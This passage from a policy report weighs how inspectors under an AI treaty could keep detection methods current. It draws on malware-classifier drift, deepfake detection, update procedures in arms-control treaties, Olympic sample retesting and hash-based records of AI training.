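Labelling 1% of the apps, or between one and two a day, brought nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Labelling everything would have meant about 138 apps a day, more than the 80 that Miller and colleagues thought an average company could manage. Setting uncertain apps aside needed no labels for training, but it left 29,391 apps for people to check in Drebin's case and 35,127 in DeepDrebin's.

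These gains are probably optimistic for a real security team, because the experiment supplied settled labels every month without delay.

Asking reviewers only about uncertain cases, like conformal rejection, misses violations that the detector confidently labels normal. Miller and colleagues instead sent reviewers files that the antivirus products had missed and that their own system was about to label harmless. They report that this raised detection by 17 percentage points over asking about the most uncertain files. An inspectorate could likewise reserve some visits for sites that the detector labels normal.

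Some systems avoid waiting for manual labels by training on their own confident predictions, but their mistakes can then become training labels. Alam and colleagues report that DroidEvolver, an early system of this kind, trained on its own errors and suddenly got much worse when researchers tested it on a realistic mix of apps. Their own system sets separate confidence limits for malware and harmless files because malware changes more. It did better than competing methods on five datasets. *LFreeDA* (2025) also adapts Windows malware classifiers without manual labels.

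Self-training is risky for treaty inspection. Alam and colleagues' method relies on malware changing gradually, so that a detector trained on older files still labels most new ones correctly. If a state switches abruptly to a carefully prepared concealment method, the detector may mislabel the new evidence and then train on those labels.

### Learning from ten examples

Once analysts recognise a new technique, they may not need many examples of it. Guldemir and colleagues designed FARM to add a malware family in two stages. It sets aside files that lie far from every known family. When at least ten of them form a dense cluster, it uses their average as a reference point for a new family. After collecting at least 100, it retrains the whole model.

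The researchers also tested how the number of examples affects accuracy. When FARM sorted files into eight new families, it was 65% accurate with one example of each family, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 75% with five examples, 77% with ten and 78% with twenty.

The difficulty is detecting that a family is new. FARM set aside 84% of files from unfamiliar families, but only 20% from a family called vobfus. Vobfus often installs two other kinds of malware that were already among FARM's known families, and its files resemble theirs. FARM recognised only 45% of vobfus files with the ten-example method, but 98% after full retraining.

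It is encouraging that even one example helps so much, because inspectors might discover only one hidden data centre. But every file in this test was malicious, whereas inspectors would have to distinguish sites that use the new method from ordinary buildings. They also could not tell from one site which of its features the next will share. To get more training data, they could stage variations of the site they found.

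### A deepfake detector with frequent updates

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, by Miyachi and Uys (2026), evaluates a system designed to shorten the whole exposure period. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the system. BitMind runs an open competition in which some participants supply synthetic images and videos and others submit detectors. Suppliers earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors. Output from new generators enters the test material within hours, and the competition records where the images came from, so nobody has to investigate whether they are fake. BitMind then adapts the winning detectors for its product.

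Miyachi and Uys tested three dated versions on media from generators that the November version had not trained on.

| Version | AUROC on images | AUROC on video |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Miyachi and Uys make clear that the later versions had trained on other media from the same generators. The scores therefore show that updates improve detection of generators included in training, but not that the newer versions are better at recognising generators they have never seen. The detectors' design may also have changed between versions.

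A second test comes closer to measuring how a frozen detector performs. The April version flagged 92.3% of images and 80.0% of videos that participants submitted in late June and early July. The files were all new, but many may have come from familiar generators. The test contained no real media, so it cannot measure the false positive rate. On a separate collection of media that circulated online in 2024, the system detected 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos at a false positive rate of 1%.

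Time is lost in getting updates to customers. New generators reached the competition within hours, but BitMind's customers were still using the April version when the paper came out at least 12 weeks later. A company can shorten that delay whenever it chooses, but an inspectorate may need the inspected state's consent to do so.

### Who must agree to a new method?

Updating detection methods is slower under a treaty at almost every stage. Inspectors may go years without a known example of a hidden training run. Labelling an example is also a political act. The United States and China still disagree about whether the small seismic events of June 2020 were a nuclear test, so seismologists cannot use them as an agreed example of a test or a non-test. The parties may also have to approve new equipment and legal powers before inspectors can use an improved method.

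Approving equipment can cause disputes even when the technology is ordinary. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members photograph one another's territory from aircraft, and members examine each new camera before it flies. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then certified it later that month.

Existing treaties give different bodies the power to change methods.

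| Procedure | What it can change | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Nothing directly, since it only advises | None |
| Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Most of the detailed rules in the annexes, and the lists of chemicals | No objection from any member within 90 days, or a decision by the members' conference |
| Full amendment of the Chemical Weapons Convention | The main text | A majority of all members with none against, then ratification by all who voted in favour |
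| New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission | Inspection rules that do not affect the parties' basic rights or duties | Both the United States and Russia |

The Scientific Advisory Board's 25 independent experts can warn of a new technique without waiting for governments to agree, but governments decide whether to act.

The technical procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful model, because members are taken to consent unless they object. The director-general has up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. Members then have 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after notification. If nobody objects, the process takes at most 420 days, or about 14 months. If a member objects and the conference fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority, so one state cannot block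 the change alone. The 2019 listing of the Novichok agents used this procedure.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, gave its commission a similar power to change technical rules without a formal amendment. Each year, the commission also agreed on the number of missile launches for which the two sides would exchange flight data. But it could do nothing without both governments. It last met in October 2021. Russia postponed a meeting planned for late 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and had not resumed it when the treaty expired in February 2026.

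An AI agreement could avoid many of these delays by letting inspectors retrain their classifiers on an agreed set of measurements. Retraining of this kind was enough to keep up with new malware in Chen and colleagues' tests. For new sensors, the agreement could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a change takes effect unless members object. Access rights are harder to change this way because states may insist on being able to refuse changes, as they can refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

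If the United States and China were the only members of an AI agreement, a two-thirds vote would not help, since either could still block a change. They would have to agree beforehand to make updates automatic or to let an outside body approve them.

Even a 14-month update procedure is too slow to stop a violation already under way, because about 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's computing limit in a month. The updated method would help inspectors catch the next hidden run, but they would need to apply it to stored evidence to find the first one.

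### Olympic samples, years later

Anti-doping bodies already re-examine stored evidence. The World Anti-Doping Code allows them to store athletes' samples and bring cases for up to ten years. In July 2016 the International Olympic Committee announced that two rounds of retests on 1,243 stored samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games had found banned substances in samples from 98 athletes.

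More cases followed, and the International Testing Agency, which later took over the London retests, eventually counted 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals from those Games.

The new methods were better mainly because they detected different traces. The body breaks a steroid down into other chemicals, and an athlete who stops taking it in time can pass a test for the ones that disappear quickly. Around 2012, chemists identified breakdown products of the steroids Turinabol and stanozolol that remain in urine for several weeks. Instruments could also measure much smaller amounts than before. The old samples already contained these traces, but laboratories had not known to look for them.

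The figure of 98 athletes is not an estimate of how common doping was, because the committee chose which samples to retest, concentrating first on athletes who might compete at the 2016 Games and then on medallists. Inspectors would also have to choose which records to re-examine. If they kept monthly records of 1,000 sites for ten years and ran a new detector with a 1% false positive rate on all 120,000 records, they would get about 1,200 false alarms. They could start with sites that an informant had mentioned or that had bought unusual equipment.

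Stored evidence needs protection from the state it concerns. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced athletes' urine with clean samples, according to an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency. When Russia handed over data from its Moscow laboratory in 2019, the agency compared the data with an earlier copy from a whistleblower and found that somebody had deleted records of positive tests.

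People involved in doping also knew about the new tests. Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the Moscow laboratory, co-wrote a 2012 paper on the long-lasting traces of Turinabol. He later admitted that he had supplied Russian athletes with steroids.

### Training records that a state cannot rewrite

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to preserve evidence about AI training:

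1. While a chip is working, it occasionally records a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The hash changes if the weights change, but does not reveal them.
2. The chip's owner keeps a training record with the data, the settings and full snapshots of the model.
3. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. The owner must produce a training record that explains each one.
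4. Inspectors check the record by recomputing samples of the training.

The hashes, like the whistleblower's copy in the Moscow case, make tampering detectable. If a state deletes or alters its training record, the record will no longer match what its chips logged. The scheme also needs a register of chips so that inspectors know which ones to sample.

Hashes take little storage. A snapshot of a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so 1,000 snapshots need 800 terabytes. Their hashes, at 32 bytes per snapshot, need only 32 kilobytes. Inspectors could keep the hashes and leave the large, commercially sensitive snapshots with the state.

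Researchers have since tested parts of this idea on small models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. A checker can compare snapshots of the model to test whether the declared data produced a given stretch of training. The method caught all the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes of this kind.

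Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the small rounding differences between chips in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded the close cases, so that the checker can round them the same way. They reproduced the training of a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2 exactly on different types of Nvidia chip.

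Both results show that later checks can work, but neither came from tests on models as large as those a treaty would limit, or on chips that record hashes securely even when a government tries to stop them. A state could also claim that a fire had destroyed its training record, so an agreement would have to treat a missing record as a violation, or at least as grounds for a more intrusive inspection.

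### Evidence that nobody collected

Re-examination works only on evidence that somebody collected. A laboratory cannot retest an athlete who never gave a sample, and inspectors cannot use hashes to check a chip that never recorded any.

Inspectors should also store detailed raw measurements, not just the detector's verdicts, because a monthly electricity total cannot show the rapid changes in power use that a later method might identify as training. One reading a second from each of 1,000 sites for ten years, at four bytes a reading, comes to about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It is harder to persuade states to let anyone keep such detailed records. One option is to encrypt them and divide the key between the state and the inspectors so that neither can read them alone, but the state could then refuse to provide its part.

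Late discovery is also less useful for AI than for sport. Olympic officials can give a medal to another athlete, but if inspectors prove in 2036 that a state trained a forbidden model in 2028, the state may have been using it for eight years. The prospect of exposure might still deter a government. If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violation at the time and a 30% chance of finding a missed one later, the total chance of detection is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. How much this deters depends on whether the officials who order the violation expect to be in power when inspectors re-examine the evidence.
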